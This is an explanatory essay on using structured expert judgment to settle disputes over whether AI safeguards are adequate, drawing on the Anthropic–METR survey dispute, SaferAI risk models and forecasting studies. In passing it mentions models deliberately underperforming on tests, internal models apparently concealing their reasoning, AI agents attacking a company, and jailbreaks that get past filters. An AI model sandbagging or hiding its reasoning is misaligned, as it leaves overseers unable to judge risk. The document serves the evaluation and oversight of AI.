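# Structured expert judgment for disputes over whether AI safeguards are adequate

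## Why reviewers disagree about AI safeguards

Structured expert judgment is a family of procedures for obtaining experts' uncertainty as numbers and combining those numbers by a rule that the organisers fix in advance. Scientists and engineers use it when a decision cannot wait for data, for example to estimate how likely a volcano is to erupt or how soon a part in a nuclear plant might fail. Companies that build the most powerful AI models face this kind of decision whenever they finish one. Before release, reviewers must judge whether the model's safeguards limit harm enough, and they often disagree.

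A safeguard is any measure meant to stop a model from causing or enabling harm. Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests, run filters (smaller programs that block dangerous text entering or leaving the model), monitor what users do, and restrict who may use the strongest versions. Each of these can fail. For example, users write "jailbreaks", prompts that get past a model's refusals, and a filter that has blocked many attempts may still miss the next one. Calling safeguards adequate means judging that together they reduce risk enough to permit release. A developer can count blocked requests and successful jailbreaks, but adequacy also depends on how many people will attack the model, how skilled they are, and how much damage one success would do, which nobody can measure beforehand.

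### Who decides, and by what test

At Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of carrying out the company's safety policy, make the final decision on whether a risk assessment and any release plan that follows from it are adequate. This rule is in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since 8 July. If the case for going ahead relies heavily on the risk that competitors' models pose anyway, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must also approve.

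The test in that policy is the quality of an argument. A developer should make "a strong argument" that, for example, individuals and small teams will not become "significantly more likely" to cause catastrophic harm through its products or through stolen copies of a model. Anthropic recommends this to the whole industry. It expects to meet the recommendation itself for the weapons risks that current models pose, but does not guarantee it. Anthropic's earlier *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) promised more flatly to keep risks "below acceptable levels". The newer version warns that one actor's view of good risk assessment may be very different from another's.

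In the April 2025 version of its *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI promises not to deploy very capable models until it has built safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. Its announcement, *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), promised "stronger requirements" for what that phrase means in practice. A commentary published the same month, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, called the standard "super vague" and said it left very unclear what level of assurance would suffice.

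On 18 August 2026, a month after its own AI agents had attacked the software company Hugging Face, OpenAI announced that it was rewriting its safety framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) and The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*. Three months later, in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), OpenAI wrote that at each stage from training to public release it now asks whether the combined protections are "sufficient for the model's capabilities and access". Its Safety Advisory Group may review the answers, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board may oversee them. Outsiders cannot easily tell who does the underlying work. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July, and OpenAI replied that the team remains, according to Constantin's *OpenAI preparedness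 team* (2026).

The February 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework allowed general release only if a corporate governance body found the safety case adequate. A safety case is a written argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a given use. The word "adequate" may soon be used more widely. OpenAI's leaders have proposed common standards under which a company would have to prove that it has adequate safeguards each time its models are about to pass a set capability limit. According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), they left open how the limits would be enforced. Two careful people can read "strong", "sufficient" or "adequate" and have quite different amounts of risk in mind.

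### Sixteen answers at Anthropic

One dispute in 2026 is unusually well documented because the reviewer, METR, published its objections line by line. METR is a research organisation that tests what AI models can do on their own and reviews developers' safety claims. It reviewed the section on automated research and development in Anthropic's February Risk Report. That section covers the danger that AI models could take over the work of researchers, especially in AI, and speed up progress faster than governments or the companies themselves could manage. Anthropic rated the risk of a catastrophe from this "very low", reasoning that Claude Opus 4.6, its most capable model at the time, could not do researchers' work.

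Anthropic's automated tests no longer gave much support to the claim that Claude Opus 4.6 fell short of an entry-level researcher. The model had reached or nearly reached the ceiling on most tasks in one internal suite. On another it scored 0.613, above the 0.6 maximum Anthropic had set for ruling out that a model matched an entry-level researcher. So Anthropic asked 16 members of its technical staff whether, given better scaffolding and tooling (the software that lets a model use tools and work through long tasks), Opus 4.6 had a more than 50% chance of becoming a drop-in replacement for an entry-level ("L4") researcher within three months. Anthropic reported the outcome in one sentence: "None of the participants believed Claude Opus 4.6 meets the threshold as defined."

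METR also received the list of questions and some detail on how Anthropic had followed up the answers. The most damaging finding in METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) is that the lowest chance a respondent could choose was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". Someone who put the chance at one in a thousand and someone who put it at 49% would have ticked the same box, so even a unanimous result is compatible with a risk that nobody would call very low.

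Five of the 16 respondents initially chose something other than the lowest box. Anthropic messaged those five directly and concluded that they had been forecasting an easier or different threshold, or had grown more pessimistic about the model on reflection. METR objected that following up only with people who gave alarming answers could bias the total in one direction, though it saw no sign of strong pressure in the summaries Anthropic gave it. Anthropic also made a counting error. One of the five never directly answered the question, even after the follow-up, but Anthropic judged that this person "was clearly answering something different" and counted the missing answer as a no. METR's corrected tally was 15 respondents who put the chance below 50% after follow-up and one who did not directly answer.

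The survey's wording was also leading. Its title was "Opus 4.6 ASL 4 AI R&D Survey", and a yes would have pointed towards the ASL-4 safety level. Staff read in its first line that their answers were a main input to ruling that level in or out. The crucial question was in a table about capabilities "that we don't expect to see" in the next three months. Staff had considered only "modest" improvements in scaffolding, and Anthropic left the word "modest" out of its published summary. METR considered these faults minor, along with the small sample. It considered it a significant problem that people may be unable to judge AI's effect on their own work at all, a concern based on its earlier randomised trials with software developers.

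METR also found a gap in Anthropic's reasoning, one that a survey could not have fixed. Anthropic had argued that Opus 4.6 could not fully automate research. But if AI systems ran all the engineering and experiments while humans only chose the direction, progress could still speed up enormously, and the danger would arrive before full automation.

Despite this, METR agreed that the risk was very low. It wrote that the evidence in Anthropic's report was "inadequate to establish" the conclusion, and that it would likely have disagreed based on that evidence alone. It agreed because of its own evaluations of Opus 4.6 and because the model had been in public use for months without credible reports of anyone automating a dangerous field of research with it. METR published two versions of the review, one of the report as it stood and one that allowed for the corrections Anthropic had promised,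 including one to the miscount.

The agreement is less useful than it seems, because METR changed its mind partly on the evidence of months of uneventful public use, which a reviewer who must decide before release won't have. METR also relied on deployment evidence in another 2026 review, of Anthropic's report on the risk that Opus 4.6 might sabotage its developer's work. METR called several subclaims weak, accepted that the risk was "very low but not negligible", and added that it would have been less confident without weeks of deployment free of major incidents. Neither METR nor Anthropic put a figure on "very low", so one may have meant one in a thousand and the other one in a million.

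METR's independence was limited because Anthropic held a general right to veto publication of the automated-research review while the two organisations were still piloting the arrangement. Anthropic requested no redactions, and METR wants to end the veto in future.

Arguments inside the companies have since grown sharper. In August Anthropic raised its rating from very low to low for a different danger, catastrophic harm from misaligned models (models that pursue aims their developers did not intend), but wrote that its own arguments "likely still support" the older rating. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the company had given a Claude model access to internal messages and asked it to review the draft, and the model's published comments described the change as "genuinely contested inside the company". In late November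 employees at Anthropic and OpenAI were reportedly worried that their most advanced internal models could become too capable to release safely, partly because some of those models showed signs of concealing their reasoning. Business Standard took this account from an Axios report that relied on unnamed sources.

### Four kinds of disagreement

People who disagree over whether safeguards are adequate may disagree about facts not yet known, what the evidence shows, what a word means, or how much risk is acceptable. Most disputes involve more than one of these, which is one reason they last so long.

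Reviewers may disagree because they lack relevant facts. From May 2025 to April 2026, Anthropic's filters against biological weapons did not run on the platforms where outside contractors rate and converse with its models. About 50,000 people had access and generated about 133 million exchanges, according to The Next Web's account of Anthropic's August report. The February report was written without considering those platforms. Two reviewers debating the strength of the filters in February would have lacked the most important fact, and they could not have reasoned their way to it. Anthropic later searched the transcripts and found no clearly concerning misuse, but it also concluded that other gaps unknown to it were now more likely. Estimates suit such questions well because a reviewer can state how likely the company is to discover another unfiltered channel within a year, and everyone can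 see a year later whether it did.

The dispute over the staff survey was mostly about evidence. Anthropic and METR had largely the same answers, but Anthropic treated them as a main reason for its rating while METR gave them little weight. Probability estimates help only in part. If each side had written down its probability before and after seeing the survey, both would have known how far apart they were and how much the survey had changed each estimate. Discussion can then bring out the reason for the gap, but it may not close it, because honest people with the same documents can still hold different estimates.

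Disputes over words are easy to miss because they look like disputes over facts. According to Anthropic, some of the five dissenters in the survey had been forecasting a different threshold. Anthropic's threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons is a larger example. It used to cover AI that could "significantly help" threat actors, and it now covers AI that can "functionally substitute" for scarce human expertise. Anthropic wrote in August that its models may give such actors significant uplift but do not meet the new threshold. Two reviewers, one using the old wording and one using the new, could agree on every fact about the models and still give opposite answers. Estimates can't settle which wording is right, but writing a question with a numerical answer forces the panel to choose a meaning before anyone answers.

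Reviewers can also disagree about how much risk is acceptable. Suppose two reviewers both put the chance of a catastrophe in the next year at one in ten thousand. One would release the model because of the good it would do in medicine, and the other would not release anything with such odds. Comparing estimates would not settle their disagreement, because their estimates are the same. A panel can tell a decision-maker how large the risk appears to be, but the decision-maker is responsible for deciding how much risk to accept. Under current policies, that responsibility falls to the companies' executives and boards.

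Readers can rarely tell from public statements which kind of dispute is under way. When OpenAI held back its model GPT-6.1 Astra in September, Andrea Baronchelli, a professor of complexity science, approved of the decision. He also pointed out in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out* that the information released so far did not show how likely this model was to cause harm. The staff who doubted in November that unreleased models could go out safely might have been disputing what the models could do, how reliable the monitoring was, what "safely" meant, or whether the risk was worth taking.

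### Judgments as numbers

Three established procedures turn judgments of this sort into numbers. In Delphi, reviewers answer anonymously over several rounds and see a summary of the group's answers before each new round. In the IDEA protocol, short for "investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate", reviewers give private estimates, discuss why they differ, and then estimate privately again. The person running the panel averages the second estimates. In Roger Cooke's classical model, reviewers also answer questions whose true answers the organisers know, and those who do well on them get more weight.

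All three depend on a few ideas from probability. For example, a commuter might say that tomorrow's bus ride will take half an hour. She also knows that 28 minutes would be normal, 45 would be annoying but no surprise, and two hours would mean that something had gone badly wrong. A probability distribution expresses all of this knowledge by spreading 100% over the possible journey times, with the most on the times she finds most likely.

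Few people can draw such a curve from their heads, so panels ask for three points on it. A 5/50/95 estimate gives the values that the reviewer thinks the true quantity has a 5%, 50% and 95% chance of falling below. The commuter might answer 22, 30 and 50 minutes. This means she sees a 5% chance of a journey under 22 minutes, 45% for one between 22 and 30, 45% for one between 30 and 50, and 5% for anything longer. The upper gap is wider than the lower one because a bus can run very late but not very early.

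One morning is not enough to judge her estimates. Even a 55-minute journey would be consistent with them, because she allowed for a journey of more than 50 minutes one day in twenty. But suppose she times 100 journeys. If her probabilities are sound, about 5, 45, 45 and 5 journeys should fall in the four ranges. If the counts are instead 4, 30, 46 and 20, the journey took more than 50 minutes one day in five. Her calibration, the match between her stated probabilities and how often things turn out that way, is then poor. She is too sure that the bus will not be very late. A panel has no daily bus to observe, so it makes the same check with one estimate on each of many different questions.

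Good calibration alone does not make a forecaster useful. The commuter could say that every journey will take between one minute and six hours and almost never be wrong, but nobody could plan a day around that estimate. A reviewer's estimates have to be both well calibrated and narrow enough to inform a decision.

METR's criticism of the staff survey was partly about calibration, which the survey's design left no way to test. If Opus 4.6 had not replaced an entry-level researcher after three months, "under 50%" would have been right both for a respondent who put the chance at 49% and for one who put it at 0.1%. METR recommended adding a "<1% chance" option or letting respondents enter any percentage. If the same 16 people had given percentages on a couple of dozen questions whose answers would later be known, Anthropic could have found out whose estimates to trust.

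## Turning "are the safeguards adequate?" into questions with numerical answers

A panel cannot usefully estimate the chance that safeguards are "adequate", because each answer would depend on how much risk the reviewer accepts. Suppose two reviewers both expect outsiders to get past a model's safeguards in about 3% of attempts, but one would tolerate 5% and the other only 1%. Asked how likely the safeguards are to be adequate, the first might say 90% and the second 5%, and a reader could not tell from those figures that both expect the same failure rate.

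Waiting for the actual success rate would not settle the matter, because if it turned out to be exactly 3%, both reviewers could claim to have been right. In *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, a paper from the AI risk management non-profit SaferAI, Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) argue that the word "significantly" has the same problem. A forecast that AI will "significantly" increase the damage from cybercrime is compatible with almost any result. If forecasters instead predicted ten times the damage and yearly losses stayed flat, they would have to re-examine their estimates.

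Aviation regulators set numerical limits on risk, while AI policies rely on words like "adequate". In the United States, failures that would prevent an aircraft from flying on and landing safely must happen less than once in a billion flight hours, or about once in 114,000 years of continuous flying. Engineers may still disagree about whether a design meets that limit, but they are judging it against the same standard. SaferAI's companion study, *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025), argues that a company that does not measure risk cannot know how much its safeguards reduce it, or justify calling the reduction sufficient.

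A panel therefore needs a question about a quantity that a later observer could check.

### Writing a question that has an answer

Epidemiologists did this well during an Ebola epidemic in the Democratic Republic of the Congo. *Forecasting the spatial spread of an Ebola epidemic in real time* describes how they asked experts each month how likely it was that reported cases in a named health zone would exceed 2, 6 or 20 in the following month. Four weeks later, anyone with the case counts could score the answers. The questions used reported cases because nobody can count infections, although this meant a zone with poor reporting would look healthier than it was.

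A question with a numerical answer has to specify a unit, a date, the conditions and what counts as the event. Suppose that 2% of attempts to jailbreak a model succeed. If the attempts are independent, an attacker who tries 100 times has an 87% chance of succeeding at least once, since 1 − 0.98^100 ≈ 0.87. One reviewer could answer "2%" and another "87%" about the same safeguard, and both would be correct. The question therefore has to state whether the percentage is per attempt, per attacker or per dangerous request.

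A question about risk needs a time limit, because nearly any bad event becomes almost certain over a long enough period. *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms* (Halstead and Righetti, 2025) asked for the probability of at least one worm attack (a worm is malicious software that spreads by itself) causing $10 billion or more of damage in 2026. Naming the year meant that all respondents estimated over the same period. They also gave a second estimate, assuming that a particular AI capability was widely available, and the median roughly tripled.

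That supposition is a condition, and it needs to be defined as carefully as the event. SaferAI asks specialists to imagine an AI system for which a certain task is the hardest it can solve. It defines this to mean that the system solves that task and easier ones more than nine times in ten, and mostly fails on harder ones. Without this definition, a specialist might have imagined a system that solved the task once by luck. Even a well-defined condition may never come true, and then nobody can score the estimate.

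The question must define the event clearly enough to settle borderline cases, and it must name who will judge them. For example, it must say whether a model has "answered" a request for a dangerous recipe if it gives half the steps, or all of them with an error in one. A facilitator can test a draft by having two colleagues separately sort the same ten borderline cases. If they sort any case differently, the wording is not ready. Decision analysts have a stricter test. They imagine a clairvoyant who can see the future but refuses to interpret anything, and they redraft the question if the clairvoyant would have to ask what it means.

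### SaferAI's risk model

The annual damage from AI-assisted crime may be too complicated to estimate in one go. SaferAI builds its estimate in six steps.

It begins by choosing scenarios, each a combination of attacker, target and method. Its lists for cyberattacks allow 560 combinations, and it modelled nine. In the second step it divides each scenario into four factors:

expected harm per year = number of actors × attempts per actor per year × chance that an attempt succeeds × harm per success

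The chance that an attack succeeds is usually a product too, because the attack has to get through several stages. Suppose, with invented figures, that a criminal group has a 50% chance of getting into a company's network. Once inside, it has a 40% chance of taking over an administrator's account, then a 50% chance of spreading to other machines, and finally a 20% chance of locking the files for ransom. The chance that the whole attack succeeds is 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.5 × 0.2, or 2%.

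The third step is to estimate a baseline value for every factor, assuming that attackers make little or no use of AI. SaferAI takes these values from past incidents and statistics and has a specialist check them. To test this check, SaferAI falsified 3 of the 12 probabilities, and the reasons given for them, before sending the list to a cybersecurity reviewer, who objected to all three. This is encouraging, but the test involved only one reviewer and one list.

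SaferAI then picks measurable indicators of what an AI system can do, currently its results on benchmarks, which are standard sets of test tasks. In the fifth step, specialists use benchmark results to estimate the four factors. For example, they might estimate how likely a criminal group is to develop a certain kind of malware if it has full access to an AI system that can solve tasks up to a given difficulty. They repeat this for about five levels of difficulty. In the last step, a computer simulation repeatedly draws one value for each factor from the range a specialist gave and multiplies the values together. The spread of the results shows how uncertain the estimate of harm is.

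The estimates in the fifth step assume "full access", so they describe the risk before the developer's refusals and filters take effect. Safeguards are then counted as changes to the four factors. Restricting who may use a model can reduce the number of actors. Monitoring accounts and closing suspicious ones reduces attempts. Refusal training and filters lower the chance of success at the stages where the attacker wanted help. A developer that spots a campaign early and warns the victims may reduce the harm from each success.

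The figures below are invented, but the arithmetic is SaferAI's.

| | Attackers without AI | Model without safeguards | Model with safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Criminal groups | 20 | 30 | 30 |
| Attempts per group per year | 10 | 20 | 12 |
| Chance that an attempt succeeds | 1% | 2% | 1.2% |
| Loss per success | $2 million | $2 million | $2 million |
| Expected loss per year | $4 million | $24 million | $8.6 million |

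Releasing this model without safeguards would add $20 million a year to expected losses. The safeguards remove about $15 million of that, leaving $4.6 million. A reviewer who doubts the safeguards can say which cell is wrong, and a decision-maker can compare the $4.6 million with a limit. This is roughly what Murray and colleagues propose. They would turn a general risk limit into one for the scenario, work out how strong the safeguards must be to stay under it, then measure whether they are that strong.

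Safeguards look weaker when attackers can try more than one route. Suppose a group has a 30% chance of getting into a network by tricking an employee and a 20% chance of getting in by exploiting a software flaw. If the two are independent, its chance of getting in by at least one route is 1 − 0.7 × 0.8, or 44%. A filter that cuts the chance of tricking an employee by two-thirds, to 10%, lowers the combined chance only to 28%.

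SaferAI acknowledges what its risk model leaves out. The risk model treats the number of attackers as unrelated to the chance of success, although more people would presumably try if more attacks worked. It probably underestimates total risk where a few extreme events cause most of the damage. It also gives no total across all scenarios, which is the figure decision-makers would most want. If testers fail to bring out an AI model's full ability, or the AI model deliberately underperforms, every factor that depends on the test results will be too low, which could affect every estimate at once.

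Nine cybersecurity experts filled in one of the nine scenarios. Their estimates varied far more for the number of actors, the number of attempts and the harm, which have no upper limit, than for the probabilities, which cannot exceed 100%. This makes it harder to assess safeguards such as access limits and account monitoring, which mainly affect the factors the experts disagreed about most. Murray and colleagues advise against basing decisions on their exact numbers for now.

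### Asking about safeguards directly

The Forecasting Research Institute asked people to estimate the outcome directly, without breaking it into parts. Its 2025 study, summarised in *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, drew on 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalists with strong records in forecasting tournaments. They estimated the chance that humans would cause an epidemic in 2028 that kills more than 100,000 people, then estimated it again under various assumptions about what AI could do and what protections were in place.

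The median expert put the chance at 0.3% with no assumptions, 1.5% assuming that AI matched the best of five teams of virologists on a test of troubleshooting laboratory experiments, and 1.25% assuming that AI enabled half of non-experts to make live influenza virus. The median fell from 1.25% to 0.4% when the experts also assumed three safeguards: the most capable models had to stay proprietary, their developers protected them against jailbreaking, and major economies required companies that sell synthetic DNA to screen customers and orders.

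This design isolates the effect of safeguards better than a question about adequacy could. The event, the year and the assumed capability stay the same, so the gap between 1.25% and 0.4% reflects only what the experts think the package would do. By these medians, the package removes about nine-tenths of the added risk. That fraction is approximate, because the difference between two medians need not equal the median of the experts' individual differences.

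A developer still could not take the 0.4% as a verdict on its own safeguards. The experts assumed that DNA orders would be screened and that a rule would keep every leading model proprietary, and both depend on governments and other companies. They also assumed that companies had protections against jailbreaking, but a release panel disagrees about how well such protections work.

The study also had a problem with timing, because most participants thought AI would not match the top virology team until after 2030. A comparison by the institute and SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, found that OpenAI's o3 model already matched it as of April 2025. So an expert whose unconditional forecast of 0.3% assumed that this capability was years away had reason, by their own conditional answer, to move some way towards 1.5%. The two cases differ slightly, because the conditional question supposed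 that AI reached this result in the first quarter of 2026, according to the institute's memo *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* reports that most forecasters have since slightly lowered their estimates for 2028, after seeing the results of a randomised laboratory trial on whether access to language models improves people's practical skills.

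Even a precisely worded question about a rare catastrophe gives experts almost no feedback on their estimates. If 2028 passes without such an epidemic, that outcome will be consistent with both an estimate of 0.3% and one of 1.5%. Finding out which was closer would take hundreds of years of the same conditions. Reviewers who need to learn from their mistakes within months have to estimate something that happens more often.

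### Probabilities for the claims in a safety case

Another approach starts from the developer's argument, or safety case, which breaks a main claim into smaller claims until each one rests on evidence. Reviewers can then give each small claim a probability. Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025) tried this in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, on a case for the claim that deploying an AI system "does not pose unacceptable cyber risk".

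Barrett and colleagues worked through one fragment of a safety case, the claim that the developer would need at most seven days to detect a new kind of AI-enabled attack and take the system offline. That claim depends on three others: monitoring detects every such attack within a day, the developer revises the safety case within five days, and it takes the system offline within one more. Four side-claims justify the steps from evidence to conclusion, for seven components in all. As an illustration, Barrett and colleagues gave the three main claims probabilities of 60%, 90% and 80%, and the side-claims between 70% and 90%. If all seven are independent and all must hold, their probabilities multiply to about 17%.

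They then worked backwards from a target of 95%. If all seven components have the same probability p, then p^7 = 0.95, so each has to be about 99.3% certain. Seven components at 95% each would give only 70%. Barrett and colleagues doubt that anyone could honestly reach 99.3% for claims about how staff will react to a kind of attack nobody has seen before. The fragment is also a small part of the full case.

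How bad this is depends on whether the claims are independent. Another method adds the doubts instead of multiplying the probabilities. Dividing five percentage points of permitted doubt among seven components leaves 0.71 points each, so each must again be about 99.3% certain. Barrett and colleagues list independence as an assumption of this method too, but the total doubt cannot exceed the sum of the individual doubts, however the claims are related. If the seven claims were either all true or all false, 95% for each would be enough. The example that came out at 17% could be anywhere from 0% to 60%, depending on how its claims are related. Barrett and colleagues point out that the monitoring, the revision and the shutdown may rely on the same budget and staff, so the claims probably depend on one another to some degree.

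Backup safeguards make a system more likely to stay safe. If either of two independent safeguards is enough to keep it safe, and each is 90% likely to hold, the chance that at least one holds is 99%. Independence is hard to establish, though, because a single jailbreak may defeat both refusal training and a filter.

The score measures how well an argument supports its conclusion. A low score does not show that a system is dangerous, because a poor argument can have a true conclusion. METR, for example, found the evidence in Anthropic's February report inadequate but agreed with the rating. The method also tends to penalise thoroughness, because each added claim lowers the score. A developer could therefore raise its score by making fewer, vaguer claims.

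Barrett and colleagues suggest that it may help to put a number in the claim itself, for example that the chance of harm above some sum of money or number of lives is no more than a stated percentage. The developer then has to argue for a figure, and the claim no longer relies on the word "unacceptable". *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025), also from SaferAI, proposes using risk models to produce the figures, because safety cases do not set out to estimate how likely or how severe a harm is. Regulators would then compare the results with limits set in advance.

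### Many narrow questions or one broad one

SaferAI's panels answer dozens of narrow questions, while the Forecasting Research Institute's answered broad ones. After SaferAI published its method, the two sides debated online which approach gives better estimates, and the question is still open.

A critic of SaferAI proposed showing cybersecurity experts the AI model and everything known about its capabilities, then asking them to estimate the annual damage directly. Experts who consider the whole outcome can allow for possibilities that a chain of multiplied factors leaves out, such as attacks increasing once criminals find them profitable, or companies spending more on defence as their losses mount. The critic also distrusted the agreement that narrow questions produce. If experts agree on every step but disagree about the total, they must disagree about how the steps fit together, and an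 organiser who supplies that structure hides the disagreement without resolving it.

Krys, who works on SaferAI's models, accepted the point about profitable attacks and stronger defences but doubted that a broad question would work better. Experts often interpret even narrow questions differently. He argued that with a broad question, each expert would picture a different scenario, and nobody would know whether their estimates differed because they disagreed about the facts or because they had pictured different scenarios. A broad estimate also doesn't show where the risk comes from, which a company needs to know before it can decide which safeguard to strengthen. He admitted that SaferAI had not compared the two approaches directly and did not know whether the gain from asking easier questions is lost when the answers are combined.

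Murray and colleagues concede a good deal to the critic in their methodology paper. They write that spelling out particular routes to harm will inevitably miss some that an expert would have allowed for without thinking about it. Narrow questions also take a lot of time to answer, and one scenario can take experts up to a month of part-time work. Errors compound when the steps are multiplied, so someone who is 30% too high on each of five steps gets a total about 3.7 times too high (1.3^5 ≈ 3.7).

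For a release decision, the critic seems to have the stronger argument, provided that someone can observe the answer to the broad question. The company needs an overall estimate, and the reviewers know things that no diagram of attack steps includes. Narrow questions are most useful afterwards, when two reviewers' estimates are far apart and they want to know why. If a reviewer's overall estimate is 2% but their estimates for the individual steps multiply to 8%, at least one of those figures is wrong, and they can look for the mistake.

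### The worked case

In an invented example, a developer wants to release a new model that it protects with refusal training, filters and account monitoring. Its own testers attacked the safeguards for two weeks and rarely succeeded. Reviewers A, B and C have read the same test report but disagree about what it implies, because the public will have far longer than two weeks and will share any attacks that work.

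The facilitator asks an independent group to write 400 requests that the developer's rules prohibit. This test set stays sealed until release. The developer cannot tune its filters to the requests, and the reviewers see only a description of the set and a few samples from outside it. On release day the facilitator opens the set to 100 paid testers from outside the company who hold ordinary customer accounts. They may use any trick they invent or read about. The facilitator then puts this question to the reviewers:

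> If the developer releases the model on the planned date with its current safeguards, what share of the 400 sealed requests will the outside testers get the model to answer within 90 days?

Each request counts once, however many testers succeed with it. It counts if the model gave the prohibited help at any time in the 90 days, even if the developer blocked the method that worked the next morning. Two out of three graders, none of whom works for the developer, must agree that the help was real, using a written guide on how to treat partial and mistaken answers. The developer may repair its safeguards as usual during the 90 days, and the reviewers should allow for that.

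Each reviewer gives 5th, 50th and 95th percentile estimates of the share of the 400 requests on which the safeguards fail. The decision-maker, here the company's release committee, has already decided that the probability of this share exceeding 5%, or 20 requests, must be below 10% for release. The 5% is the highest failure rate the committee will tolerate, and the 10% limits the risk it will accept that the true rate is higher.

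A reviewer who answered 0.5%, 2% and 4% would be inside the limit, since a 95% chance of a share below 4% leaves less than a 5% chance of one above 5%. Someone who answered 2%, 6% and 15% would be far outside it, because they think a share above 5% is more likely than not. An answer of 1%, 3% and 8% puts the chance of exceeding 5% somewhere between 5% and 50%, so the facilitator needs a rule for filling in the curve between the three points to determine whether the answer is inside the limit.

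This quantity is easier to check than the annual damage from cybercrime, but it is further from what the committee cares about. All 400 requests count equally, although one answer about a dangerous pathogen could matter more than a dozen about petty fraud. The testers may be less patient than a hostile government, and turning the share into harm would still require estimates of how many people attack the model and what they do with the answers. If the committee holds the model back, the 90 days never begin, and nobody finds out whether the most pessimistic reviewer was right.

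## Who should sit on the panel: specialists, forecasters and language models

The reviewers have to estimate the answer to the question about the 400 sealed requests, so the facilitator needs people who can estimate it well. Specialists who break AI safeguards for a living know which tricks work but may have no practice at giving estimates as percentages, while experienced forecasters may never have seen a jailbreak. The developer's engineers know the filters best, but they probably want the model released. Language models can now produce estimates too, quickly and cheaply.

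### How many reviewers, and who picks them

Past panels have varied widely in size. Nine cybersecurity experts filled in SaferAI's scenario. According to *Scalable Delphi* (Lorenz and Fritz, 2026), a 2019 study of how much melting ice sheets will raise sea levels used 22 specialists, and an American study of accident risks at five nuclear plants used several hundred over several years. The nuclear study had hundreds of separate quantities to estimate.

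For a single question, extra reviewers soon add little because their mistakes overlap. They have read the same test report, and many of them trained in the same places. Suppose all reviewers are equally skilled and any two reviewers' errors have a correlation of ρ, where 0 means the errors are unrelated and 1 means the two always err together. Averaging n of them is then as good as averaging this many reviewers whose errors are unrelated:

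n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

If the correlation between reviewers' errors, ρ, is 0.3 (an illustrative figure), five reviewers are equivalent to 2.3 independent ones, ten to 2.7 and fifty to 3.2. No panel would be equivalent to more than 3.3. If the facilitator picked ten people from more varied backgrounds and ρ fell to 0.1, they would be equivalent to 5.3. About ten reviewers therefore seems a sensible target for one question about safeguards, since with only three or four, one odd answer can move the average a long way. Any further effort should go into making the reviewers less alike.

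Published guidance for outside AI reviewers also favours variety, though it sets no number. More than 100 researchers and heads of organisations signed AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter about outside reviewers who work inside AI companies. They ask each company to bring in several organisations with deep technical expertise in different areas of risk, and to let evaluators report where they disagree with one another and with the company's staff.

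The letter does not cover how to choose individual reviewers, and developers now have a large say in the choice. In November OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. In many cases OpenAI can approve each member of the team, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). A company with that power could tilt the result just by preferring people it found reasonable last time. A facilitator could avoid this by asking several outside bodies for names and inviting the people who appear on more than one list. The developer could still object to a name for a stated reason, such as a security risk, and the facilitator could publish the number of objections.

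### Forecasters against specialists in a laboratory trial

The best recent evidence on which skills to look for comes from biology. In 2025 Active Site, a non-profit that evaluates AI in biology, ran a randomised trial of whether language models help novices with laboratory work. Its 153 participants had eight weeks, all the materials they needed and very little instruction. The three core tasks were growing human cells over several generations, assembling pieces of DNA into a plasmid (a small ring of DNA), and producing a harmless, common laboratory virus. Both groups had the internet, and one also had several language models from that summer, some with their biosecurity safeguards removed.

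Before the results came in, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 77 people to predict what share of each group would complete all three tasks. The forecasters were 30 superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions), 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists.

| Median forecast of the share completing all three tasks | Internet only | Internet and language models |
|---|---|---|
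| 30 superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| 30 biosecurity experts | between 8% and 30% | between 16% and 40% |
| 17 virologists | 30% | 40% |
| All 77 | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The gap between 6.6% and 5.2% was not statistically significant, so the trial found no sign that the models helped. Most forecasters had expected them to help a lot. The superforecasters' predictions were closest to both results, and those of the virologists, who know the laboratory work best, were furthest away. Virologists may overestimate novices because they now find the steps easy, though the study did not test this explanation.

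The ranking also depends on the question. Superforecasters were much better than virologists at predicting how many novices would succeed, but not clearly better at predicting the size of AI's effect, which is what a safety reviewer most wants to know. The superforecasters' median forecasts implied that language models would double the success rate, while the virologists' implied an increase of only a third.

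The statistical evidence for differences between the groups is weak. The institute ran four t-tests, and none gave a p-value (the chance of a gap at least as large as the one observed if the groups did not really differ) below the usual threshold of 0.05. For the group with language models, the virologists' median was 40%, against 20% for everyone else (p = 0.065). For the internet-only group, it was 30% against 10% (p = 0.179). Comparing superforecasters with all the specialists together gave p-values of 0.239 and 0.727. The 0.727 looks strange beside medians of 8% and 20%, but a t-test compares averages, and a few extreme answers can bring averages close together when medians are far apart.

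The institute also resampled its forecasters at random many times to check whether the groups stayed in the same order. They did in more than 75% of the resamples, which the institute calls robust. That seems generous, since the order may have changed in almost a quarter of them.

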